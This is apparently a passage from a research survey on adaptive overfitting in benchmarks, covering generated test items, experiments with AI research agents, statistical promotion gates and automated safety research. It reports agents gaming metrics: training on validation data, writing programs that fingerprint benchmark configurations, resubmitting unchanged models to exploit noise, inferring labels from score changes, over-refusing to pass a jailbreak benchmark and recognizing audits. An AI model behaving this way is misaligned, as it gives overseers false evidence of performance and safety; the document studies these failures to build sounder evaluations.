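*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 generators for mathematics problems with adjustable difficulty. It trains a model on the two easiest levels and tests it on those and harder ones. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents over 100 generators for tasks such as algebra, logic and games, and tests models on tasks they had not trained on. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 generators and, for part of the study, sets aside 50 at random.

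| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Easy logic puzzles | Easy / harder puzzles of the same kind | +61 / +53 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Easy geometry | Easy / harder problems of the same kind | +31 / +8 points |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Tasks from one category | A held-out task from that category | +2.0 to +11.7 points |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra tasks | +29.1 points |
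| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K, two models | +0.5 points each |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH, two models | +1.1 and +9.7 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | All 400 generators | Six outside benchmarks, average | +3.4 points |

The geometry result shows how training can widen the second part of the error. If half the population consisted of harder problems and the generator produced only easy ones, training would raise the score by 31 points but population accuracy by only 19.5. Sun and colleagues also trained a model on two skills separately, but it improved little on problems that combine them. On problems that look familiar but need a different strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

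Several of the smaller gains are uncertain. Stojanovski and colleagues tested each category on one held-out task of 50 problems, so a gain of 2.0 points is one problem. They call the improvement on GSM8K consistent, but it is only 0.5 points, less than half the standard error of either score. Training on one category sometimes lowered scores on another, by up to 2.3 points.

Zeng and colleagues give the clearest evidence on the effect of the number of generators. They trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators and tested them on 2,500 problems from the 50 held-out generators. Accuracy rose with the number of training generators for every model. A single generator already produces unlimited problems, so adding items did not replace adding generators. The gain on outside benchmarks came from a model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Continuing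 with that data added only 0.5 points and used more than three times as much compute. Training against generators can therefore raise p as well as G. But the same team produced both the training and held-out generators, so the experiment can't show how well models would do on tasks that team would not have thought of.

An evaluator can keep the generator hidden to prevent direct training on it. The scores still reveal information about the templates, and anyone who sees a few versions of an item can often reconstruct its template. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. No published study seems to have compared a hidden and a public version of the same generator, so it is unclear how much secrecy helps.

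### Items written by a language model

A language model can write more varied items than a template, but nobody has specified exactly what it may produce. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows how much these items can differ from what the evaluator intended. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added an irrelevant remark to each question, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They did not release these questions, so the replication had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable.

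On these 945 questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. A second language model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 were. Many of the others, such as one that gave a second price for the same item, could reasonably change the answer. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically significant.

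The test had therefore mostly measured how models handle ambiguous questions. The share of bad items is uncertain, because another model applying the same check kept 36% instead of 12%. With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so irrelevant remarks could still have a small effect. The original questions may also have been better than the replacements.

Using a language model to write the generator instead of the items doesn't avoid the problem. Zeng and colleagues tried this and found it hard to get unambiguous instructions, varied and valid problems, and reliable checks of the answers. They wrote all 400 generators by hand. Items from a language model also come without a list of templates, so an evaluator can't easily tell how many independent items they amount to. If the model reuses a few ideas, the effective sample size may be far smaller than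 the number of items.

### Defences and their limits

An evaluator can reserve some templates for occasional checks. A model that has adapted to the visible templates will usually do worse on the held-out ones. However, with 20 held-out templates, a single check has a margin of error of 30 points, and every further check reuses the same templates. The held-out templates also omit any cases that the generator omits. In the example with 70% coverage, the model would still score 100% on held-out templates if they covered only the same kinds of cases as the visible ones.

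Several independent generators can cover more of the population than one. If two generators each miss 30% of cases and their omissions are unrelated, both miss only 9% of cases. A model that is perfect on everything covered and 40% accurate elsewhere would have a true accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 82% for one generator. But authors with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same cases, and in the worst case the second generator adds no coverage. Publishing a separate score for each generator also gives the analyst feedback on several criteria. Allouah and Duchi showed that such feedback is much easier to exploit than a single ranking.

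The only direct check on the second part of the error is a sample of natural cases. With 738 of them, an evaluator can measure one finished model's population accuracy to within 5 points, which is enough to expose an 18-point gap. These cases need human labels, and because they are a finite holdout, the evaluator needs more of them if the analyst receives feedback from them. They also often miss rare failures. A kind of case that makes up 0.1% of the population has a 48% chance of not appearing in a sample of 738, whereas a template can produce it on demand once somebody has thought of it.

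## Controlled experiments with AI research agents

Language models can now carry out the whole cycle of changing a model, training it and checking its score. Researchers can log every query such an agent makes, limit what it sees, and replace it with a fresh copy with no memory, which is impossible with a human analyst. Several experiments from 2026 used this control to measure how much agents overfit and how well different safeguards work.

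### Passing a strategy to a fresh agent

Bertran and colleagues tested Arora and Zhang's proposal that successful models have short descriptions. They gave Claude agents eight tasks. Five were classification tasks: census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of sentences, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other three, agents trained a language model, an image generator and a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Except in the language-modelling task, the agents queried validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items. The researchers measured performance on new data using a second set of the same size, which no agent could see.

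The experiment had three steps.

1. An *explorer* edited a training script, trained a model, received its validation score and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. Its instructions were neutral and told it to let the metric decide.
2. For each checkpoint at which the explorer had set a new record, a *compressor* read the log and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. Other agents checked the description for gaps.
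3. A *reproducer* received only this description and the training data. It had no validation data, code or log, and its instructions forbade any search over settings.

The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on the hidden data in all eight tasks. The explorers could have overfit, since a majority vote with 300 queries on 5,000 coin-toss labels would gain about 8 points.

Reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32-token descriptions, and at the same number with 64-token descriptions. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues took a language model with about 30 non-default settings and shortened its description from 64 tokens to 4. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, where the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the network.

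Eight of the 38 matches out of 41 are weak evidence, because a reproducer counted as matching if its score was within 5% of the explorer's. Those eight came from the sentiment and census income tasks, where reproducers with a blank description averaged 91.1% and 79.2%. The best explorers with one-bit feedback, which did at least as well as those with full scores, reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so a reproducer that knew nothing about the strategy would have passed on both tasks. Gene expression is a better test, because reproducers with a blank description scored 61.8%, compared with about 75% for the best explorer. Reproducers with a description matched at all four gene expression checkpoints.

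### One-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues also ran each task three times with full scores and three times with their one-bit mechanism, which reports only whether a submission beats the best so far. On the hidden data, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with full scores on all eight tasks. The researchers infer that agents mostly choose between clearly different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in one-bit feedback.

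For the five classification tasks, the transcript-counting bound gave 95% intervals that extended 0.6 to 2.5 points from the validation score. The validation and hidden scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, and all the differences lay inside the intervals.

These runs were limited to 50 queries. With so few, even a majority vote on 5,000 binary labels would gain only about 3 points, so the results provide little evidence about searches with thousands of queries. Training runs on GPUs were also limited to 5 to 10 minutes, which left much room for large improvements. On ImageNet, for example, the final accuracy was 66%. An agent that has already found the large improvements may benefit more from exact scores.

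### Agents with access to the validation data

If a high score comes from peculiarities of the validation items, a fresh agent without those items shouldn't be able to reproduce it. To test this prediction, Bertran and colleagues made overfitting as easy as possible. They told explorers that their sole objective was to maximize the validation score, and let them read the validation items and labels. On five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10), and on two of those five they added wrong labels.

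The explorers responded by training on the validation data. Some added it to the training set, and others fine-tuned a finished model on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. Reproducers then received descriptions of up to 128 tokens. A checkpoint failed if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

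| Explorer's validation score compared with hidden data | Reproducer failed to match | Reproducer matched |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% better (38 checkpoints) | 38 | 0 |
| At most 10% better (64 checkpoints) | 6 | 58 |

Every overfitted checkpoint thus failed to reproduce. The six other failures may include milder overfitting, since a gap of 8% would count as honest in this table. But the thresholds are too coarse to catch the gaps seen in ordinary practice. For example, an explorer with a validation score of 80% and a true accuracy of 77% would pass.

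The test also covers only one kind of overfitting. All these agents copied information directly from the validation items, which an agent that sees only scores can't do. In principle, 128 tokens could transmit the result of a majority-vote attack. Recording which of 1,000 random guesses to invert takes 1,000 bits, and 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 2,100 bits. The check works as long as the compressor describes a method and doesn't deliberately encode facts about the data.

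Because the instructions, the agents' access and often the size of the validation set changed together, the experiment can't show which change caused the overfitting. A condition with aggressive instructions and access only to scores would have been an informative comparison.

### Programs that recognize the benchmark

*Gaming Without an Attacker* gives evidence that agents can overfit without aggressive instructions or access to hidden items. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up GPU programs in 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model saw the speed and correctness of its latest program on a few test configurations, such as particular grid sizes, and wrote a revised version. The loop kept a revision only if it raised the overall score. The winning program was then scored once on a configuration the loop had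 never used.

In 53 runs, the winning program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the configurations used in the search. In 16 of these runs (30%), it was less than 5% faster on the held-out configuration or gave wrong results there. Each failure was assigned a cause based on an inspection of the code.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed on search configurations | Speed on held-out configuration |
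|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code only for the tested configurations | 9 | Fourier transform with a fast path for one grid size | 2.95 times | 0.23 times |
| Wrong results on untested configurations | 2 | Incorrect constant in code that the search never ran | 36.5 times | failed |
| Method suited only to the tested data | 3 | Scheduling that assumes evenly spread inputs | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
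| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | Memory speed already at its limit | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

Most programs in the first two groups *fingerprint* the benchmark, meaning that they check which configuration is running and switch to code written for it, although nobody had asked for this. One task's rules forbade hard-coding configuration values, and the winning program complied by reading the value at run time and then branching on it. Another program had no such branch, but its rewritten subroutine doubled the speed in the tested mode and cut it to a third of the original in the held-out mode, where it overloaded the processor's fast memory.

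The failure rate leaves out some fingerprinting. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special code for it, so their programs passed. In reruns without this information, the special code disappeared, and in one case the held-out result dropped from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. One model also wrote special code for a standard cryptographic setting it had not been told about. A sealed holdout thus protects an evaluation only if the analyst can neither learn nor guess its contents.

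The conditions in these tests were very different from those in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Bertran and colleagues' agents had thousands of items drawn at random from the same population as the hidden ones. In the speed tests, the sample was typically three hand-picked configurations, and the program could read which one it was running on. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker*, certifying ten rounds of one-bit feedback to within a tenth of the score range would take about 530 configurations. The held-out configuration was also often of a different kind from those in the sample, so many failures resemble the second part of a generator's error, the cases its templates leave out.

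The 30% is a rough estimate from one run per model and task on a single type of computer. When three of the runs were repeated, one reached the same held-out slowdown through a different fingerprint, and another did not reproduce the original win.

### Noise or overfitting

*AIRA_2* (2026), which presents an AI research agent, attributes apparent overfitting in such agents to evaluation noise. This is a serious alternative to adaptive overfitting, because picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even when the search doesn't adapt to the test. Longer searches pick from more scores, so this inflation grows with search length, as adaptive overfitting would.

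More items or repeated measurements reduce noise, but they don't prevent adaptive overfitting, because an analyst who adapts to detailed feedback can exploit even a precise score. To separate the two problems, researchers could run the same search twice, once with feedback from the set used for selection and once with feedback from an independent set of equal size. Only the first search can adapt to the selection set, so a larger gap in that search would indicate adaptive overfitting.

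Noise can't explain the clearest signs of overfitting. Each speed measurement was the median of three repetitions of ten timed runs, so noise is very unlikely to have made an improved program appear to run at a quarter of the original speed. The special-purpose code is also visible in the programs themselves. Noise is a better explanation for gaps of a point or less.

### Counting promotion histories

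Some agents modify their own prompts, tools or code and keep the changes that raise their score. A *promotion gate* is the rule that decides which changes to keep. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call a promotion false if the accepted change doesn't improve performance on the population. They distinguish three sources of false promotions:

- **Selection within a round.** The best-scoring of several candidates tends to be one that got lucky on the evaluation items.
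- **Repeated testing.** Over many rounds, some test will probably give a wrong result.
- **Adaptive dependence.** Earlier results on the same items influence later candidates.

Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with selection and repetition, which would occur even with new items in every round. They don't deal with adaptive dependence. The gate that Sun and colleagues propose, called REUSE, covers it by counting histories. The language model that suggests changes learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any. Suppose it submits K candidates per round, and the gate has made p promotions before round t. Those promotions can fall in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, and each can select any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p)·K^p possible histories. Each history determines the current system and the next K candidates, whatever the evaluation items are. For a total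 error probability α, the gate gives each comparison the share

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

These shares add up to at most α over all rounds, histories and candidates. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, however the candidates adapt to earlier decisions.

For pass/fail items, the gate uses only the items where the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most one half. REUSE assigns half of δ to this test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. With eight candidates and α = 5%, the test in the first round has an error level of about 0.0008. If the two systems differ on 100 items, the candidate must win at least 67 of them.

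The required gain grows during a long search. With 2,000 items and systems that differ on 10% of them, a candidate needs a gain of about 2.7 points in round 1 and about 7 points in round 200, after five promotions.

Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of gates that compare a standardized gain with a threshold can't avoid some increase of this kind. In their attack, each candidate combines a small real improvement with a useless random feature. The improvement is just large enough that the gate promotes the candidate only if the feature happens to fit the evaluation items. After enough promotions, the attacker submits all the successful features together with no further real improvement. Like a majority vote, this final candidate scores well on the reused items but gains nothing on the population. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't directly cover pass/fail tests.

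### The Covertype trial

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain features. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard classifier's settings. They used a separate set of 50,000 items to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. They repeated the search with 30 random seeds for each gate and evaluation set size. The table shows four of the eight gates, with gains in percentage points over the starting classifier.

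| Gate | Promotions (2,000 items) | False promotions (2,000 items) | Final gain (2,000 items) | Excess of reused-set gain (2,000 items) | False promotions (10,000 items) | Final gain (10,000 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the eight, if it beats the current system | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Separate test of each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 3 | 7.23 |
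| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 7.19 |

Choosing the highest score produced many false promotions but hardly any overfitting. After up to 1,600 comparisons on 2,000 items, the reused set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points. With the same number of comparisons and items, a majority vote on coin-toss labels would reach a gap of about 26 points. The false promotions also did little lasting harm. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later promotions more than made up for such losses.

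REUSE had an advantage over the other gates because it first screened changes on 20,000 development items and submitted only promising ones to the gate. In ten further runs with 2,000 evaluation items, it tested an average of 4.3 candidates per run. Its error budget therefore had to cover very few histories, and its first test could use an error level 200 times as high as the level used by the gate that divided 5% among 1,600 tests. When Sun and colleagues sent one candidate to the gate in every round, REUSE again made no false promotions, but only 30 promotions in 30 runs instead of 97. Much of REUSE's final gain therefore probably comes from the screening.

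They also checked whether the final test was necessary, using a weaker screen with only 500 development items. In ten runs with 10,000 evaluation items, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement. Without the test, the process made six false promotions, but final accuracy did not differ significantly.

The trial can't show that counting histories prevented false promotions, because the gate that divided 5% equally also made none in more than 230 promotions across the two sizes. That gate has no valid guarantee when candidates adapt to scores. Selection and repeated testing could explain all the false promotions in the table. The theorem is the main reason to trust REUSE against a more determined analyst.

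Although the average gains were equal, the median gain in the runs with 2,000 items was 7.18 points for the highest-score rule and 6.93 for REUSE. Four runs with gains between 9.7 and 10.8 points raised REUSE's average. Most other runs gained about 7 points, which suggests that the limited menu of settings restricted progress more than the gate did. A small model choosing from such a menu can't write programs that recognize the test, so the result may not apply to agents that can.

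### What different gates assume about independence

PACE and SGM, two other gates for self-modifying agents, also use statistical tests. According to Sun and colleagues, PACE controls the error of each decision with a sequential test, which an evaluator can check after every item and stop at any time. SGM divides one error budget among all the tests in a run. They say both guarantees require each candidate to be independent of the items used to test it. The Covertype trial included only simplified imitations of PACE and SGM, in the second and third rows of the table, so it does not show how well the actual methods perform.

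An evaluator can meet the independence condition by drawing new items after each candidate is final. Lonkar (2026) builds a gate on this principle in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. A candidate may depend on everything that happened earlier, but changing it after seeing the results requires a new sample.

| Gate | What a candidate may depend on | What the guarantee covers |
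|---|---|---|
| PACE | Nothing learned from the test items | Each decision separately |
| SGM | Nothing learned from the test items | All decisions in the run |
| Evidence-governed adoption | All earlier results, but not the new items | All decisions in the run |
| One-bit mechanism | Earlier "improved or not" replies from the same items | Accuracy of every record-setting model |
| REUSE | Earlier promotion decisions from the same items | A real gain at every promotion |

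Sun and colleagues also list the one-bit mechanism among methods that fail to account for what promotion decisions reveal. This criticism seems mistaken, because Bertran and colleagues count exactly those decisions in their proof. A different limitation is that the mechanism shows each record-setting model's score is roughly right, but a new record may still be a false improvement if its interval overlaps the previous record's.

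Measuring the gains of 1,000 successive candidates to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 7.9 million fresh items. Lonkar requires still more data, because an update may change an agent's style in a way that an automatic judge overrates. For each candidate, the evaluator compares the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as a human panel, on a separate sample.

The same gate also guards against gradual losses in abilities the agent is supposed to keep. If the gate compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to 1 point each time, ten updates could reduce an ability by 10 points. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and requires an explicit test before anyone replaces that reference. So far, the design has been supported only by a simulation and has not been tried on a real agent.

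Self-modification can also leak information about the test set in ways that these proofs don't cover. An agent has to read the evaluation tasks to attempt them. If it stores them in memory that persists into the next round, later candidates depend on the tasks themselves, and REUSE's guarantee no longer holds even though the gate released only its decisions. Drawing new tasks for each candidate avoids this problem, unless the new tasks repeat old ones.

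## What the results imply for a safety metric queried thousands of times

Suppose an AI agent searches for ways to make a model safer. It trains a model, scores it on a safety metric such as the share of harmful requests refused, and uses the score to plan its next attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports searches of this kind at Anthropic. The calculations below assume 10,000 queries, at most 20 reported improvements, and a required confidence of 95%.

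### The cost of a 3-point margin

Under the one-bit mechanism of Bertran and colleagues, which reports only whether a submission beats the best so far, the twentieth improvement has

N = C(9,999, 19) ≈ 8 × 10^58

possible histories. By the counting bound, the margin of error on n reused items is

√(ln(2 · 20 · N / 0.05) / (2n)),

or 11.9 points for 5,000 items. If the metric shows that the final model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the guarantee only places the true rate above 78%. A margin of 3 points takes about 79,000 items.

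With fresh items for every query, a 3-point margin takes about 7,200 items per query, or 72 million in all, which is 900 times as many as the reused set contains. The agent can then see full scores and make any number of improvements. Reuse requires 11 times as many model answers, because every submitted model has to answer all 79,000 items, for a total of 790 million answers over the whole search. Reuse is therefore cheaper when people have to write or label the items, but fresh items are cheaper when a program can produce them and running the models is the main expense.

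An accurate score does not show that the latest change helped. Sun and colleagues derive the smallest gain that their promotion gate, REUSE, can reliably detect. If two models get different results on 10% of the items, that gain for a twentieth promotion at the end of this search is about 8 points with 5,000 items, or 2 points with 79,000.

### Rare failures

Safety evaluators often care about failures much rarer than 3%. Suppose a model shows no failures in n = 50,000 cases. If its true failure rate is r and the evaluator chose it before drawing the cases, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n, which is at most e^(−rn). Setting this equal to δ = 5% gives an upper limit of

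r ≤ ln(1/δ)/n ≈ 0.006%.

In the agent's search, the model with the clean record could have come from any of N histories. The union bound multiplies the probability by N, so the limit becomes

r ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

For the twentieth improvement, the limit is (135.6 + 3.0)/50,000, or about 0.28%. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail about 2,800 times a day, compared with 60 times under the first limit. Bringing the limit back down to 0.006% takes about 2.3 million cases.

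A search can easily invalidate the first limit. Suppose the first model has a true failure rate of 0.038% and fails on 19 of the 50,000 cases. The agent tries thousands of narrow fixes, such as refusing every prompt that contains a particular rare word, and keeps 19 that each remove one failure. After 20 reported improvements, the last model fails on none of the cases. Its true failure rate may still be close to 0.038%, six times the limit for a model fixed in advance.

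### What breaks the guarantee

The one-bit bound assumes that the test items are independent of one another and influence the search only through the counted replies. Like Sun and colleagues' guarantee, it also assumes that the items are independent of everything that shaped the agent and its starting model. The table shows how the guaranteed margin on 5,000 items changes under other arrangements.

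| Arrangement | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| One agent, one metric | 12 points |
| Five agents with a full budget each, sharing their findings | 27 points |
| One agent with a separate one-bit reply on each of ten criteria | 37 points |
| One agent, with items that are 20 variants each of 250 scenarios | 53 points |
| Items that the agent can read or already knows | none |

Five agents that share findings count as one analyst with 50,000 queries and 100 improvements. Sharing does no harm if they also share a single budget. Isolating them may slow the search. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents exchanged results, the best method for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

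The row with ten criteria allows 20 improvements on each. Allouah and Duchi have shown that the penalty can rise steeply even when a leaderboard reports only the best model under each weighting. For the scenarios, as with templates, the guarantee can be based on only 250 independent items. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle when they check whether a benchmark is large enough, by counting the underlying scenarios in a set made from templates.

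Public benchmarks make the independence condition hard to verify. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could search the web, and both the agents and the models they trained may have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. A monitor read each method's code and rejected any use of benchmark data, but it could not check what a model had memorized.

Finally, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so a bound on its behaviour under test conditions may not hold in use. In some of their searches, Chen and colleagues rejected models that showed more signs of recognizing an audit than the untrained model did. Their judge rated what the model wrote, so a model that recognized the audit without mentioning it would pass this check.

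### When the metric is wrong on the population too

Reuse bounds limit only the gap between a score and the metric's population value, so the metric may still measure safety badly. Suppose an automated judge detects 95% of blunt harmful answers but only half of the harmful answers that open with a warning. Model A gives blunt harmful answers to 10% of requests, so its measured failure rate is 9.5%. Model B gives harmful answers to 16% of requests, always after a warning, so its measured failure rate is 8%. The agent switches to B, although B's true failure rate is 6 percentage points higher.

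Chen and colleagues ran into a simple version of this problem, because a model that refuses everything looks safe on a jailbreak benchmark. When they let agents optimize a single benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. One rejected model complied with 6% of harmless requests. A separate check on harmless requests caught these methods, but such checks exist only for flaws someone anticipated.

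Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated safety research could produce convincing results with critical errors that both people and agents miss. They expect this mainly where people find the work hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid that danger. In the first version of their report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because many of these benchmarks depend on a language model's judgment.

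### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours devising training methods in parallel for an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents scored about 150 methods per failure on three to five benchmarks that averaged about 200 examples each. After each submission, they saw the combined score, the result on every benchmark and a pass/fail verdict on general capabilities.

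With 200 pass/fail examples, the margin of error is 9.6 points for one model fixed in advance and 14.7 points for 150 such models. If the 150 submissions are adaptive, so that each can depend on the full scores of earlier ones, counting the possible transcripts gives no useful guarantee. Even if each reply were a single bit and at most 20 replies reported an improvement, the margin would be 39 points.

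The majority-vote attack is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent that never sees the test examples "cannot overfit a benchmark". With 150 queries on 200 coin-toss labels, the attack would gain about 25 points without revealing a single example. But it requires control over a model's individual answers, which agents may not get from half an hour of training, so the actual overfitting was probably much smaller. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 submissions as cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had tried to exploit noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score.

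The strongest evidence of real progress comes from benchmarks hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues held out one for each failure, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and questions the target over several turns, while a judge scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

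These tests show that the methods help, but not that the benchmark scores are accurate. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The table gives Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
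| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Raising benchmark scores from low to middling made the models much safer, but raising them from middling to high made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations: the benchmarks may offer nothing more to learn, the small models may be near their limit, or safety may still be improving steadily but too slowly to notice. They don't list overfitting to a few hundred examples, which would also produce this pattern. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

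Transfer depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The metric was probably too narrow in this case, and a larger sample from the same benchmark would not have helped.

Small samples also weakened the capability check. Instruction-following accuracy fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every winning method passed the check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

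In two longer searches, 12 agents worked for a week on larger models and used Petri itself as the metric. They scored 340 and 227 submissions, each on an audit of 548 conversations. The winners only just passed the check for excessive refusals, and after hundreds of attempts, a method that close to the cut-off may have passed by luck. Because the searches used the audit as their target, it cannot also serve as an independent final test, and Chen and colleagues report no other hidden test for these runs.

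The report also doesn't seem to include the winning methods' scores on new examples from the benchmarks the agents had optimized for. Comparing those scores with the ones on the reused examples would show how much the latter overstate the gains. Anthropic adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The metric was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for methods that two of the researchers had tuned for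 a week.

The agents could submit unlimited predictions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in the score. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure of, but at two queries per label, 10,000 queries would reveal all 5,000 labels. Under the one-bit rule, the same method would stop working after 19 corrected predictions, a gain of only 0.4 points. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions helped only at very low limits, such as about ten over hundreds of hours.

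Of the two methods Wen and colleagues selected, one carried over to both mathematics and coding tasks, and the other only to mathematics. A trial on a production model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents also found shortcuts, such as assuming the most common answer to a problem is correct. These shortcuts also worked on test data from a different source, so a hidden test with the same flaw would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues don't seem to report the total number of submissions, so readers can't compute a margin afterwards.

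*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that trains models to avoid safety failures, and reports lower failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

### What an evaluator can choose

An evaluator can use one dataset to guide the search and a sealed one to support the final claim. The sealed set must be independent of the search set. A *finalist* is a model that the evaluator tests on the sealed set. The table compares this approach with the two options above.

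| Feedback to the agent | Items for a 3-point margin | Upper limit after no failures in 50,000 cases | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores on fresh items | 72 million | 0.024%, with 50,000 new cases per query | All 10,000 |
| One bit per query on reused items | 79,000 | 0.28% | Up to 20 improvements |
| Anything from a search set, plus pass/fail verdicts on 20 finalists | 9,800 sealed | 0.034% | All finalists |
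| The same, but the run ends at the first pass | 3,700 sealed | 0.012% | Finalists up to the first pass |
| Anything from a search set, and nothing from the sealed set | 2,050 sealed | 0.006% | One final model |

If the run ends at the first pass, every earlier verdict must have been "fail". The agent's sequence of finalists is then the same whatever the sealed set contains, so the evaluator only has to allow for 20 models. In all three sealed designs, however, scores from the search set carry no guarantee. An agent may spend weeks overfitting to that set, and the evaluator finds out only when a finalist fails.

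The limits on queries and improvements also determine when the evaluator retires a set. Under the one-bit rule, the required size is roughly proportional to the number of improvements, so using several sets in succession takes few more items in total than using one. Three sets of 27,000 items, each allowing seven improvements and a third of the queries, give the same 3-point margin as one set of 79,000. If one set leaks, the evaluator loses only that set. But comparisons between models scored on different sets are less precise, unless the evaluator rescores the older model on the new items.

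Sealing results requires the evaluator to provide separate development data, because the agent still needs some detailed feedback to diagnose failures. People who see the sealed results must not pass on hints. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks counted towards the score, but stored the hidden benchmark under a separate user account that only the evaluation program could read.

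To check whether the metric is valid, the evaluator needs people to review a random sample of the final model's answers, including those the automated judge accepted. If they review 2,050 answers and find no failure that the judge missed, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.15% of cases. That is 24 times the 0.006% limit from 50,000 automated cases, so a stronger safety claim would require more human review.
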